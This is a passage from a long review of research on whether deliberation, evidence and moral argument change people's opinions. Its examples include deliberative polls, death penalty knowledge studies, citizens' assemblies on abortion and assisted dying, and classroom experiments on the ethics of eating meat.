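To find out what changes people's views during discussion, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from a third event, a 2021 deliberative poll with 617 participants from American colleges. A language model rated 6,232 statements on whether they supported the proposal, whether they gave examples or anecdotes ("justification"), and whether they introduced something new ("novelty").

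Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it. Each extra point of average support, on a scale from 0 to 2, went with a shift of 1.6 points on the 0–10 opinion scale. The shift was 1.2 points among people who said nothing about the proposal, so the effect wasn't just speakers persuading themselves. The link was stronger where statements were better justified, with the shift rising from 1.6 to about 2.1 points in groups one point above average on the five-point justification scale. The novelty of the statements made no significant difference.

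The evidence that justification matters more than novelty is weaker than it first appears. The estimate for justification is 0.47 (standard error 0.20), and the estimate for novelty is −0.12 (standard error 0.29). The 95% interval for novelty runs from about −0.69 to 0.45, so novelty could matter almost as much as justification appears to. Goyal and colleagues say that they may need a better measure of novelty. If the difference is real, it is a problem for the view that deliberation works by spreading new information.

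The event also had no control group. Groups whose members had already changed their minds while reading the briefing would voice more support and show more change. Examples and anecdotes can also be information.

### Eighty studies

Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberation and polarization*, reviewed 80 published studies of group discussion, from classroom exercises lasting under an hour to citizens' assemblies that met over several weekends. Discussion increased polarization in 29 studies and reduced it in 31. The other 20 showed no effect or mixed results.

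This near-even split hides large differences between kinds of discussion.

| Kind of study | Polarization increased | Polarization decreased |
|---|---|---|
| With a facilitator (46 studies) | 24% | 52% |
| Without a facilitator (25) | 56% | 16% |
| Mixed groups (42) | 26% | 55% |
| Like-minded groups (11) | 64% | 27% |
| Political science (39) | 35% | 59% |
| Social psychology (19) | 58% | 16% |

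Deliberative polls have facilitators and mixed groups, and political scientists run most of them, so the three comparisons overlap heavily. Caluwaerts and colleagues can't tell whether facilitators help people weigh arguments fairly or subtly convey what the researchers hope to see. They also suspect that journals in each field are more likely to publish the results that field expects.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how studies define "polarization". Of the 53 studies that measured opinions rather than feelings about other groups, 27 counted a group as polarized if it moved as a whole towards one extreme. A group can do this while its members agree as much as ever, so such a shift isn't evidence that better-informed people disagree more.

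Studies of feelings between groups had more encouraging results, with discussion reducing hostility in 54% of them and increasing it in 25%. But 71 of the 80 studies measured effects only immediately after the discussion, and the results of America in One Room suggest that many of these effects would fade.

### Does evidence drive people apart?

The classic evidence that information divides people is *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, along with details of each study, criticisms of it and replies to those criticisms.

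The students judged the studies by their conclusions. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 and the other at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. This is biased assimilation, in which people accept evidence that fits their view and look for faults in evidence that doesn't. At the end, supporters said they favoured the death penalty more than before, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they favoured it less, by 1.7.

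If mixed evidence pushes supporters and opponents further apart, giving both sides the full facts could make their disagreement worse. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated Lord and colleagues' experiment exactly with 118 people online and found the same pattern. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour, and opponents 3.1 points against. But Guess and Coppock don't think the experiment supports Lord and colleagues' conclusion.

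The students reported their own change, and people asked how their view has changed may instead state their current view. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization in such self-reports. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's attitudes before and after reading the evidence has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that individuals sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

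Guess and Coppock mainly object that everyone in the 1979 study read the same evidence, so nobody can say what the students would have thought if they had read something else. In their own larger experiment, they randomly varied how much evidence people saw for and against deterrence. Supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received, on every measure of change the researchers used.

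There was a hint of this in a 1979 experiment on the death penalty. When students had seen only a study's result, before reading its details and criticisms of it, supporters and opponents of the death penalty reported shifting their views in the same direction. A result in favour of deterrence moved supporters by 1.3 points and opponents by 0.4, while a result against it moved them by −0.7 and −0.9.

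People can disagree about the quality of a study and still both learn from it. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty is 80% sure that it deters murder and an opponent is 20% sure. Both think a new study is equally likely to be sound, with a correct result, or worthless, with a result no better than a coin toss. The study finds no deterrence. By Bayes' rule, the supporter should now be 57% sure of deterrence and the opponent 8% sure. The supporter should also be 71% sure that the study was worthless, and the opponent 38% sure. Their ratings of the study differ sharply, much as the students' did, but both have moved towards its conclusion.

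In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock finds across many randomised survey experiments that information tends to move people on both sides of an issue in the same direction and by similar amounts. The effects are usually small, so people still disagree afterwards, which may be why it looks as if they ignored the evidence.

Parallel updating can also explain why well-informed partisans are often further apart than less-informed ones. If Democrats mostly see evidence for a policy and Republicans mostly see evidence against it, both can respond sensibly and end up further apart. In that case they diverge because they have read different evidence, and the gap should shrink if both sides read all of it.

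### Are people who are good with numbers more biased?

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, and his colleagues argued in a different way that ability divides people, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They showed people the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to do harm, because 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the others. At a glance, though, it seems to work, because 223 is the largest number. People who scored well on a numeracy test were better at interpreting the results correctly.

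Other people saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In this group, numeracy helped people find the correct answer mainly when that answer suited their politics. As a result, highly numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more about what the numbers showed than less numerate ones did. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their reasoning ability selectively, to protect the views of their political group.

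If that were generally true, an informed extrapolation that also made people better at reasoning could push them further apart. But later studies give little support to the idea. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment on a large scale. People did favour answers that suited their politics, but there was no good evidence for the theory's prediction that this bias grows with numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American probability sample.

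Even the original result may not involve loyalty to a group. Someone who already has good reason to think that a gun ban works will be surprised by a table that seems to show the opposite, and may check the arithmetic more carefully. The experiment also tested how people read one table, and didn't track whether their opinions about gun control changed.

### When should we expect agreement?

Opponents are most likely to converge when they meet with balanced information and a facilitator, and when they start far apart because each side has heard different arguments. The narrowing of the party gaps in Dallas is the clearest example. Even there, much of the convergence came from both parties moving in the same direction, one further than the other, and the convergence largely disappeared within ten months.

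Parallel movement is the better prediction when everyone gets the same short piece of evidence in private, as in most survey experiments.

People's views seem to diverge only under special conditions. Groups of like-minded people without a facilitator often become more extreme, and if each side has such a group, the two sides will move apart. The same can happen if people choose their own sources. In both cases people learn a one-sided selection of the available information, so neither is a good model of someone with much fuller information. But when people's interests conflict, learning what a policy would do to them may make them disagree more, however complete their information is.

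Disagreement about facts should shrink as evidence accumulates. If the supporter and opponent of the death penalty saw five independent studies like the one above, all finding no deterrence, the supporter's confidence in deterrence would fall from 80% to under 2%, and the opponent's from 20% to about 0.1%. They would then agree almost completely about deterrence, but they might still disagree about the death penalty if one of them thinks murderers deserve to die.

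It is much harder to say how much political disagreement would remain once people agreed on the facts. The parties were still 3 points apart in Dallas, but the whole gap shouldn't be attributed to values, because participants had limited time to learn about each proposal. If each of the five subjects had one 90-minute group discussion and one 90-minute session with experts, participants had about 19 minutes for each of the 47 proposals.

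## Do facts change moral judgements?

Some of the disagreement that remains once people know the same facts presumably comes from their values. Suppose Ruth and Owen both support the death penalty for murder. Ruth wants as few murders as possible and thinks executions deter murder. Owen thinks anyone who murders deserves to die. Both then read convincing evidence that executions prevent no more murders than life imprisonment does. The evidence removes Ruth's reason for supporting the death penalty but not Owen's.

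A moral judgement usually combines a belief about the world with a value, and a fact can directly change only the belief. Ruth has changed her belief about deterrence, but she still wants fewer murders. Facts can also affect values indirectly. For example, visiting death row might make Owen feel that nobody deserves to be there, even if nothing he sees contradicts his earlier beliefs.

Owen's view also depends on some facts. Clarke, Lambert and Whitt (2001) point out in *Executing the Innocent* that people who want retribution still rely on factual premises, above all that the condemned person is guilty. The facts that matter to Owen should therefore differ from those that matter to Ruth.

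| Fact, if true | Ruth (deterrence) | Owen (desert) |
|---|---|---|
| Executions deter no better than life imprisonment | Removes her reason | Irrelevant |
| Executions cost more than life imprisonment | Matters, because the money might prevent murders in other ways | Mostly irrelevant |
| Courts sometimes condemn innocent people | A cost to weigh against the murders prevented | Some people die who don't deserve to |
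| Race affects who gets a death sentence | Mostly irrelevant to deterrence | Equally guilty people get different punishments |

### Marshall's claim

Researchers have tested whether facts change people's moral views of the death penalty for about fifty years, because a Supreme Court justice made a constitutional argument depend on it. In *Furman v. Georgia*, Thurgood Marshall (1972) voted to strike down Georgia's death penalty as cruel and unusual punishment. He argued in part that Americans found the penalty morally unacceptable. He thought opinion polls couldn't settle this, because Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment. He asked instead whether they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable" if they were fully informed about its purposes and drawbacks.

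Marshall's claim is about what people would prefer if they were informed, but it doesn't require them to reason well. He wrote that the test depended on the "subjective, emotional reactions of informed citizens".

Justice Thurgood Marshall listed facts he thought critical to an informed judgement, including that the death penalty deters no better than life imprisonment, that it costs more, that courts rarely impose it on murderers, and that most murderers are model prisoners who obey the law after their release. He was almost sure these facts would convince the average citizen that the death penalty was unwise, but less sure they would convince her it was wrong, because she might want retribution.

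Marshall answered that nobody had seriously proposed retribution as a legitimate goal of American society, and he couldn't believe that Americans would knowingly support "purposeless vengeance". For anyone who still hesitated, he added that the death penalty fell disproportionately on black people and the poor, had killed innocent people, and distorted the whole criminal justice system.

Later researchers turned this passage into three hypotheses: that people know little about the death penalty, that learning about it makes them less supportive, and that it has little effect on people who want retribution. Marshall raised the third as a problem and then dismissed it, though it is often described as his exception. He seems to have underestimated the problem, since Clarke and colleagues report that retribution has become the main reason Americans give for supporting the penalty.

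By 1976, 35 states had passed new death penalty laws. In *Gregg v. Georgia*, Marshall admitted that these laws had a significant bearing on whether Americans found the death penalty acceptable, but he argued that they couldn't be conclusive if the test was informed opinion. That follows from his premises, but it also makes it hard to refute the claim that informed people would oppose the death penalty. If people still support the death penalty after a lecture or a course, a defender of the claim can always reply that they don't yet know enough.

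### Essays and polls

Vidmar and Sarat (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, ran the first test, with 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts. As Clarke and colleagues describe it, participants read one of four essays. One criticised the deterrence argument; another covered discrimination, botched executions and the psychological effects of years on death row; a third combined the two; and the fourth was on a different subject. Support for the death penalty fell substantially among people who read about it, but most of them did not end up opposing it. The session took about an hour and left no time for discussion.

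In a 1981 Canadian study, Vidmar and Dittenhoffer gave students much more information, through a 3,500-word essay, library readings and group discussions. Opposition to the death penalty rose from 33% to 71%, the largest change in this literature. But only 39 students took part, including the comparison group. The percentages would fit an experimental group of 21, in which the number of opponents rose from 7 to 15. The students were also volunteers, and the discussions may have influenced them in ways unrelated to facts.

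Pollsters have also tried changing a single belief. In a 1989 analysis by Hans Zeisel and Alec Gallup, described by the history website Bunk, 71% of Americans supported the death penalty, but only 55% did when they considered evidence that it doesn't deter murder. In Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross's 1983 study of 500 Californians, most said their view wouldn't change if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence.

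National trends also suggest that most supporters of the death penalty don't base their view on deterrence. In the University of Michigan's *Professor traces public support for the death penalty* (1995), Ellsworth and Samuel Gross report that support rose from 47% in 1966 to nearly three-quarters, while belief in deterrence declined. If most supporters had based their view on deterrence, support should have fallen too, unless something else, such as fear of crime, was raising it.

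Supporters of the death penalty may cite deterrence because it sounds more respectable than revenge. If so, their support doesn't depend on the belief that executions deter, much as someone's attitude to immigration may not depend on their high guess about the number of immigrants. However, in Guess and Coppock's experiment on deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they read, so the belief must matter to some extent.

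### Courses on the death penalty

People who spend an hour with an essay are still far from fully informed. Starting in the 1980s, the criminologist Robert Bohm and his colleagues tested students who took a course on capital punishment. In *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991) studied 272 students at a university in Alabama. 190 of them took a class that met for two hours a day, five days a week, for four weeks. It covered court decisions, deterrence, cost, religion, retribution, racial inequality and wrongful convictions. The other 82 took different courses.

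Support for the death penalty had fallen modestly after 40 hours of teaching, and most of the class still favoured it. The students had chosen the course, so they may have been unusually open to changing their minds. A smaller study by Wright, Bohm and Jamieson in 1995 also found a slight fall in support. Fewer of its students supported the death penalty when the alternative was a guaranteed life sentence without parole. This difference could arise without anyone learning a fact or changing a value, because the students were comparing the death penalty with a different alternative.

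In its review of earlier research, *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition* (Harmon, Falco and Taylor, 2022) reports that black students in Bohm's classes changed their views more than white students did, and that black men were especially likely to become strongly opposed to the death penalty. They mainly cited racial discrimination and the execution of innocent people as their reasons. Across the classes, students' views on how the system works in practice, including discrimination and wrongful executions, changed significantly, but their views on deterrence and retribution didn't.

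Bohm and his colleagues then followed the students for years, which few researchers in this field have done. Bohm, Vogel and Maisto (1993) sent questionnaires to all 120 students from a set of these classes two and three years after the course, and 88% replied. Bohm and Vogel (2004) reached 69 of them more than ten years after the course.

According to the abstract of *More Than Ten Years After*, support for the death penalty in general fell significantly during the course but had returned to its original level two to three years later. After more than ten years, it was slightly higher than at the first follow-up. Answers to a separate set of questions, about personal involvement, didn't change significantly at any stage.

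The students may have forgotten what they learned, or they may have gone back to hearing what everyone else heard. National support was still rising in those years, so some of the return might have happened in any group of students, but the course evidently didn't keep them from following that trend.

Marla Sandys studied a class of 23 students in 1995 and found that their views hadn't returned to their starting point about a year after the course. Her students led many of the discussions and presented a controversial topic, which may have helped the change last. Harmon and colleagues suggest that a year may be too soon for the change to wear off. With 23 people, it is hard to choose between these explanations.

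### A newer course

Harmon and colleagues surveyed 122 students before and after a semester-long course at a small Catholic university in the north-eastern United States. The instructor presented arguments on both sides and tried not to reveal her own position. The average score on an 18-question test rose from 49% to 64%. Opposition to the death penalty rose from 30.3 to 32.45 on a scale made up of 11 five-point questions.

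If the scale runs from 11 to 55, as those questions imply, the 2.15-point increase is about 5% of its range. The increase is about a fifth of the standard deviation of scores before the course. Students' willingness to watch or carry out an execution didn't change significantly.

Although the average change was small, 89 of the 122 students became more opposed. But there was no comparison group, and some students would have answered slightly differently the second time anyway.

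Harmon and colleagues think that balanced teaching may explain why the change was so modest. If they are right, the larger changes in some earlier studies may partly reflect one-sided material. Students who knew the correct answers about cost, deterrence and societies' tendency to abolish the death penalty were more opposed to it at the end. Knowing about wrongful convictions made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. These comparisons don't show which facts changed minds, because students who already opposed the death penalty may have remembered facts against it more easily.

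*Does depth of information matter?* (2024) compares a full course on the death penalty with a one-week lecture on it and a sociology class that didn't cover it. Among the 168 students, those who took the full course were more likely to gain knowledge and to become more opposed to the death penalty. More information therefore seems to produce more change, at least over one semester. But students who sign up for a whole course on the subject may respond to information differently from those who hear about it in a general introduction.

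### Do people who want retribution respond less?

In Amherst, people who strongly endorsed retribution hardly changed their views, while others changed more. Bohm, Clark and Aveni found the same pattern in the two classes where they tested for it. Supporters who scored high on an eight-item list of retributive statements didn't change significantly, while those who scored low became significantly less supportive.

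The example of Ruth and Owen predicts this, but there is another explanation. People who want retribution also tend to support the death penalty more strongly. A small push may make someone who only just favours it switch sides, but have no visible effect on someone who strongly favours it. Their different responses could then come from how strongly they hold the view, rather than why they hold it.

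More recent results don't show this pattern. *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion* (Lee, Bohm and Pazzani, 2014) compared students in a death penalty class with students in another criminal justice class. Supporters of the death penalty didn't change their views, whether they scored high or low on retribution, which shows that people without a strong retributive commitment can be just as hard to persuade. Learning about the death penalty also didn't change students' positions on retribution itself, which fits the idea that facts don't change values.

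The most careful test is probably *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty on retributivists* (Watamura, Ioku and Mukai, 2023), which used members of a Japanese online panel instead of students. The researchers first asked 8,000 people for their view of the death penalty and their main reason. About 45% supported it as retribution, 27% as a deterrent and 12% for other reasons. Two weeks later, the researchers invited only supporters to take part in experiments. The delay matters because earlier researchers had asked for a reason and then immediately asked whether people would change their minds if executions didn't deter, which put obvious pressure on anyone who had just said "deterrence" to say yes.

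In the first experiment, some people read a short essay arguing that the death penalty doesn't deter crime, and others read about how the police are organised. The essay had no significant effect on supporters of the death penalty, whether or not they had chosen deterrence as their reason. This is surprising for those who had, since the essay argued against that reason. Japanese readers may have thought the evidence irrelevant because they could see from the title that it came from American research. Those who chose deterrence may also have cared less about it than they claimed.

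In a second experiment, an essay about a man who spent nine years locked up after a wrongful arrest made people less supportive. It had a similar effect on those who wanted retribution and those who gave other reasons.

Watamura and colleagues conclude that the third hypothesis is wrong. But these two experiments had only about 60 people in each of four groups. By a rough calculation, the essay's effects on the two kinds of supporter would have to differ by about half a standard deviation for the difference to be statistically significant. So the experiments make it unlikely that only non-retributivists respond to such stories, but retributivists could still be somewhat harder to persuade.

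### Wrongful convictions

Wrongful convictions should trouble Owen at least as much as Ruth. Suppose that 4.1% of the people a state executes, or about one in 24, are innocent. If Ruth counts every innocent life equally and sets aside the lives of the guilty, she should still support executions if she thinks that 24 of them prevent more than one murder. Owen can't accept that trade so easily, because he wants people to get what they deserve, and the innocent person doesn't deserve to be executed.

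Clarke and colleagues tested whether this matters to real supporters of the death penalty by giving a small convenience sample an essay. The essay reported that for every five to seven executions in the United States, courts had exonerated and released one person from death row. Support became less intense at every point on the scale, but only a few people changed their views dramatically. The researchers call this a pilot study, and they didn't directly measure how many participants were retributivists.

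The effect may be modest partly because many supporters had already taken wrongful executions into account. In Ellsworth and Ross's survey, 46% of supporters believed that innocent people had been executed, compared with 69% of opponents. Evidence confirming that belief would give these supporters no new reason to change their minds. Others may think that better lawyers and DNA tests can fix the problem, and so blame the courts rather than the punishment. That view depends partly on a factual question, whether these measures would work, and Clarke and colleagues argue that they would not.

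Watamura and colleagues also tested the effect of giving people only the rate of wrongful convictions. In their third experiment, telling people that 4.1% of murder convictions are wrong reduced support. In the fourth, which used the same figure and some lower ones, support rose. Among people who didn't rely on retribution, estimated support was 60% with no figure and 75% with the 4.1% figure. Among retributivists, it rose from 79% to 88%.

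The researchers suggest that people resisted because they felt someone was trying to change their minds, but this doesn't explain why the same number had the opposite effect a little earlier. The published account of the fourth experiment is also hard to follow, because it describes the lowest figure, 0.027%, as weakening support among non-retributivists, although the estimated percentages show support rising from 60% to 66%. The number's effect is therefore unclear. The story about one man had a clearer effect, perhaps because it was vivid, but a vivid story can have too much influence if the case is rare.

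### Abortion and assisted dying

Citizens' assemblies and juries give randomly selected people much more time to consider a moral question than most experiments do. They work much like deliberative polls, except that members vote on recommendations at the end. Governments have used them to address abortion and assisted dying, issues on which many politicians would rather not take the lead.

From 1983, Ireland's constitution gave a fetus a right to life equal to the pregnant woman's, which ruled out abortion in nearly all cases. A Citizens' Assembly of 99 members and a judge as chair spent five weekends on the subject in 2016 and 2017. In the final ballots, 87% voted against keeping the clause in full, and 64% voted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In the referendum of May 2018, 66.4% voted to remove the clause and let parliament make the law on abortion.

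The assembly's 64% vote and the referendum's 66.4% vote were on different questions, so their similarity is weak evidence that the assembly predicted public opinion. The assembly's 87% vote was in some ways closer to the referendum question, although it included people who wanted to amend the clause rather than delete it. By the referendum, voters had also heard another year of public argument. The result is good evidence that the assembly's views weren't far from what the public would accept, but it doesn't show that deliberation changed anyone's mind.

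The French and English results on assisted dying have the same limitation.

| Body | People | Proposal | Final vote in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Citizens' Assembly, 2016–17 | 99 members | Abortion without restriction as to reason | 64% |
| French citizens' convention, 2022–23 | 184 members | Active help to die, under some conditions | About 76% |
| English citizens' jury, 2024 | 28 voting jurors | A law permitting assisted dying | 20 jurors (71%) |

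These are all final votes, and there is no comparable vote from the start. Opinion polls in France and Britain had found majorities for assisted dying long before these bodies met, so few members may have changed their minds. It is also possible that many did, in both directions. The English jury, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics organised, had only 28 members, and support could easily have been 15 points higher or lower in another random sample of that size.

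Final votes show how much disagreement remained. The French convention met for nine long weekends, far longer than a deliberative poll, and about a quarter of its voting members still opposed active help to die. Seven of the English jurors opposed changing the law, and one was undecided. Some opponents may have had practical worries, such as whether a law could protect vulnerable people from pressure. Others may think that deliberately ending a life is wrong however well the law works. More deliberation might settle the practical worries, but facts about safeguards wouldn't answer the moral objection.

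### How do the changes compare?

The best before-and-after figures for moral questions still come from studies of the death penalty. On a scale from 0 to 1, views changed by about 0.05 in Harmon and colleagues' course. The average net change in the 21 deliberative polls described earlier was 0.09. In Manchester, where the subject was crime, the average was 0.05, and views on the death penalty itself changed almost not at all.

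A semester of teaching changed students' views on the death penalty about as much as a weekend changed the public's views on typical questions about crime, and less than a weekend changed views on many other policies. Since the students had more time to learn, this suggests that views on the death penalty are harder to change. The comparison is rough, though, because students differ from random samples of the public, and the course had no small groups assigned to question politicians.

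Views on the death penalty may also be unusually hard to change, because people have thought about it for years and many see it as a symbol of justice. Imputation gives larger estimated shifts on some other moral issues, including the drop of about 14 points in support for requiring married women to notify their husbands before an abortion. Those estimates may be too high, but the notification law raises obvious questions about what would happen to the women affected, and people can change their views of it without changing their basic beliefs about abortion.

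Changes in people's views on the death penalty seem to last no longer than changes in their views on ordinary policies. The Alabama researchers found that students' views on the death penalty had returned to their starting point within two to three years. In the Dallas poll, views on immigration and foreign policy had mostly returned within ten months. Nobody surveyed the Alabama students at ten months, so these results don't show which changes fade faster.

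When views on the death penalty changed, they mostly moved towards opposition, a more consistent direction than in deliberative polls. The material may explain much of this, since Marshall's facts all count against the penalty and many of the essays argued only one side. When researchers gave 187 undergraduates information that either supported or opposed the death penalty, opponents who read the favourable material became less opposed, but the views of supporters who read the critical material didn't change significantly.

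That result goes against the idea that information about the death penalty can only push people towards abolition. If Marshall was right about the facts, a balanced course should still shift opinion somewhat towards opposition, as Harmon and colleagues' course did. How far someone like Owen should move depends mainly on how often courts sentence innocent people to death and whether anyone can prevent it. A complete account of deterrence would not change his view.

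## Do moral arguments and ethics teaching change moral views?

An argument might change Owen's mind about the death penalty even if no fact would. Suppose a friend asks him whether torturers deserve to be tortured. Owen thinks they don't, so he has to either explain why murderers still deserve to die or give up the idea that a punishment should match the crime. He has noticed that his own principle implies something he can't accept, without learning anything new about courts or executions.

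The friend's question is a counterexample. Someone making a moral argument can also ask people to treat similar cases alike, or to choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which of the people affected they will be. All of these arguments rely mainly on what a person already believes.

Someone could know every fact and still have missed such an argument, so an idealised judge needs arguments as well as facts. Railton's A+ has both because he knows everything and reasons without error, so he would have thought of the torturers himself.

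Real moral arguments usually contain factual claims too. In "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism", the philosopher James Rachels argues that modern meat production makes animals suffer enormously, and that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify that suffering. The first claim is factual and the second is moral. A student who changes her mind after reading Rachels may have learned something about farms, accepted the moral claim, or connected two things she already believed.

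### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

The best experiments on ethics teaching used Rachels's essay. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,143 students in four introductory philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. They chose meat as the topic partly because they expected students' opinions about it to be unsettled, so the study was more likely to find a change than one on a more settled topic.

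For one week in 2017, about half of the students read Rachels's ten pages and discussed them for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. The rest did the same with an essay by Singer on giving to charity. Each group could also watch a video on its topic. In the spring classes, the researchers sorted most students into the two groups by slowly raising the enrolment limits on paired discussion sections, which is close to random assignment. They couldn't use this method in the autumn, when the sorting was more haphazard.

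About a week after the discussions, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The average answers differed by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about the average net change over a weekend of deliberative polling, and twice the change in views on the death penalty during Harmon and colleagues' semester-long course.

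*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) repeated the experiment with 730 students in 2019, this time with everyone studying Rachels's essay. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% at the start of the term to 54% a few days after the discussions. There was no control group for opinions, so something else during the term could have contributed, but the average change was again about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale.

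The researchers didn't ask about opinions again later, so these changes could have faded as quickly as those in some deliberative polls.

### Did students eat differently?

Students' meals give some evidence of whether they meant what they said on the questionnaire. Schwitzgebel expected the teaching to have no detectable effect on what students bought, while Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat. The researchers obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students in the first study, and for 113 students in the classes and 226 who weren't taking them in the second. The table shows the share of purchases that contained meat, leaving out purchases under $4.99, which were often just snacks or drinks.

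| Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, studied meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2017, studied charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2019, studied meat | 51% | 42% |
| 2019, not in the classes | 52% | 53% |

Many students seem to have cut down slightly on meat. In the first study, only one student appeared to have become a vegetarian.

Students in the first study also received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and the same share of each group, 10%, chose a vegetarian or vegan meal. But only a third of the students used their vouchers. If the teaching had affected these choices as strongly as it affected the receipts, the vegetarian share would have risen from about 10% to 12%, a difference far too small to detect with 373 vouchers.

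Students' moral opinions were only weakly related to what they bought. In the second study, 20% of all purchases by students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical contained meat, compared with 26% for the others. A fall in meat purchases therefore doesn't reliably show how many people have changed their moral view. Some students may have bought less meat because they started acting on a view they already held, and others may have changed their view without buying less meat.

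The change in purchases lasted at least several weeks, but the pandemic prevented the researchers from following students for a year. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar study by Jalil and others at Occidental College, in which economics students were taught for about 55 minutes about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. The share of their purchases containing meat fell from 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to about its old level by the end of the year. However, a later analysis of climate teaching and more than 100,000 meals found a fall of 5.6 points, with no sign of a reversal over three years.

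Most attempts to reduce meat eating have had smaller effects. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* summarises a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of 112 interventions from randomised trials. The interventions reduced consumption by an average of 0.07 standard deviations (95% interval 0.02 to 0.12). By a standard conversion, the changes in the table are about 0.14 standard deviations in 2017 and 0.20 in 2019. In *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, Jan (2025) criticised how the meta-analysis handled missing data and estimated effect sizes, so the 0.07 figure is uncertain.

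Small trials can show much larger effects. In *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025), about 20% of British students who watched a video on the ethics or environmental effects of animal farming chose a plant-based meal for a free formal dinner, compared with none in the control group. But the trial had only 102 students, split into three groups, and neither video had a statistically significant effect on its own.

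### Was it the argument?

The psychologist Nina Strohminger, interviewed by Scientific American about the first study, found it hard to believe that one day in class could have made the difference, and couldn't rule out an unknown confounder. The second study makes a chance difference between the groups less likely, but something about the class other than Rachels's reasoning may still have changed students' minds.

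Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence had the most effect and rational argument the least, while his co-authors thought that reason might have played a larger part. In the first study, everyone who taught the meat sections was a vegetarian, and some told their students so. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% among one teaching assistant's students to 59% among another's. Most students also watched at least part of the video, which contained upsetting footage.

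The second study partly tested these explanations. About half of the students saw the video in class, and the rest spent the whole session in discussion. Agreement rose from 35% to 51% among those who saw the video and from 37% to 56% among those who didn't, so the video wasn't necessary for the change. It may have had more effect on meals, since the share of all purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 21% with the video and from 30% to 25% without it. The drop without the video was only just statistically significant.

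Most of the teaching assistants in the second study ate meat. Their students' opinions changed too, even when the assistants had said they ate meat. Students whose assistants said they were vegetarian ended up more opposed to eating meat than those whose assistants said they weren't, by about 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale. A teacher's example may therefore matter, but it can't explain the whole change.

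Students could also have influenced one another. At the end of each session, the teaching assistants left the room and students could anonymously pledge not to eat factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. 39% did, but the share ranged from 5% in one section to 79% in another. One assistant reported that a student stood up and said they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Students answered the opinion questionnaire privately, days later, so their answers were less exposed to this kind of pressure.

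Schwitzgebel and Singer's explanations also leave open whether students responded to Rachels's moral claim or to his facts. Schwitzgebel and colleagues acknowledge that just mentioning how farms produce meat might make people uncomfortable about eating it. Researchers could test this by giving one group only the facts about farms and another group the same facts with the argument.

A further problem is that students read an essay against eating meat but none defending it, although the teaching assistants presented objections in the discussions. Students who had read a good reply to Rachels might have changed their views less. Schwitzgebel and colleagues reply that philosophy teachers often assign a reading on only one side, especially the side most students are likely to oppose, and then discuss both sides in class. They also chose the topic partly because philosophers who write about it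 mostly agree that typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. Those philosophers disagree mainly about whether avoiding it is a duty or just good. But they may have taken up the subject because they already objected to eating meat.

### An argument that didn't work

Singer's essay on charity had no such effect, although students studied it in the same classes for the same length of time. He argues that it is unethical to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save the life of someone in poverty. Each half of the class served as the comparison group for the other, so the questionnaire measured the effects of both essays. In the table, a positive number means that students who read an essay agreed with its conclusion more than students who read the other essay did.

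| Statement | Difference (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | +0.10 |
| I should feel guilty if I eat it | +0.08 |
| I plan to avoid it when I can | +0.05 |
| Spending a lot on luxuries is unethical | −0.03 |
| I should feel guilty if I do it | −0.02 |
| I plan to avoid doing it | −0.06 |

The first two differences on luxuries could easily be due to chance, but the third was clearly significant. Students who had read that they should give up luxuries were less inclined to do so than students who had read about animals.

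The researchers suggest that students may have reacted against the challenge to their spending. The students may also have realised how much they would have to give up, since Singer counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury. It may instead have been the comparison group whose views changed. Reading about factory farms might have made those students more willing to give up pleasures in general, although the two groups gave similar answers about casual sex and illegal music downloads, which neither essay discussed.

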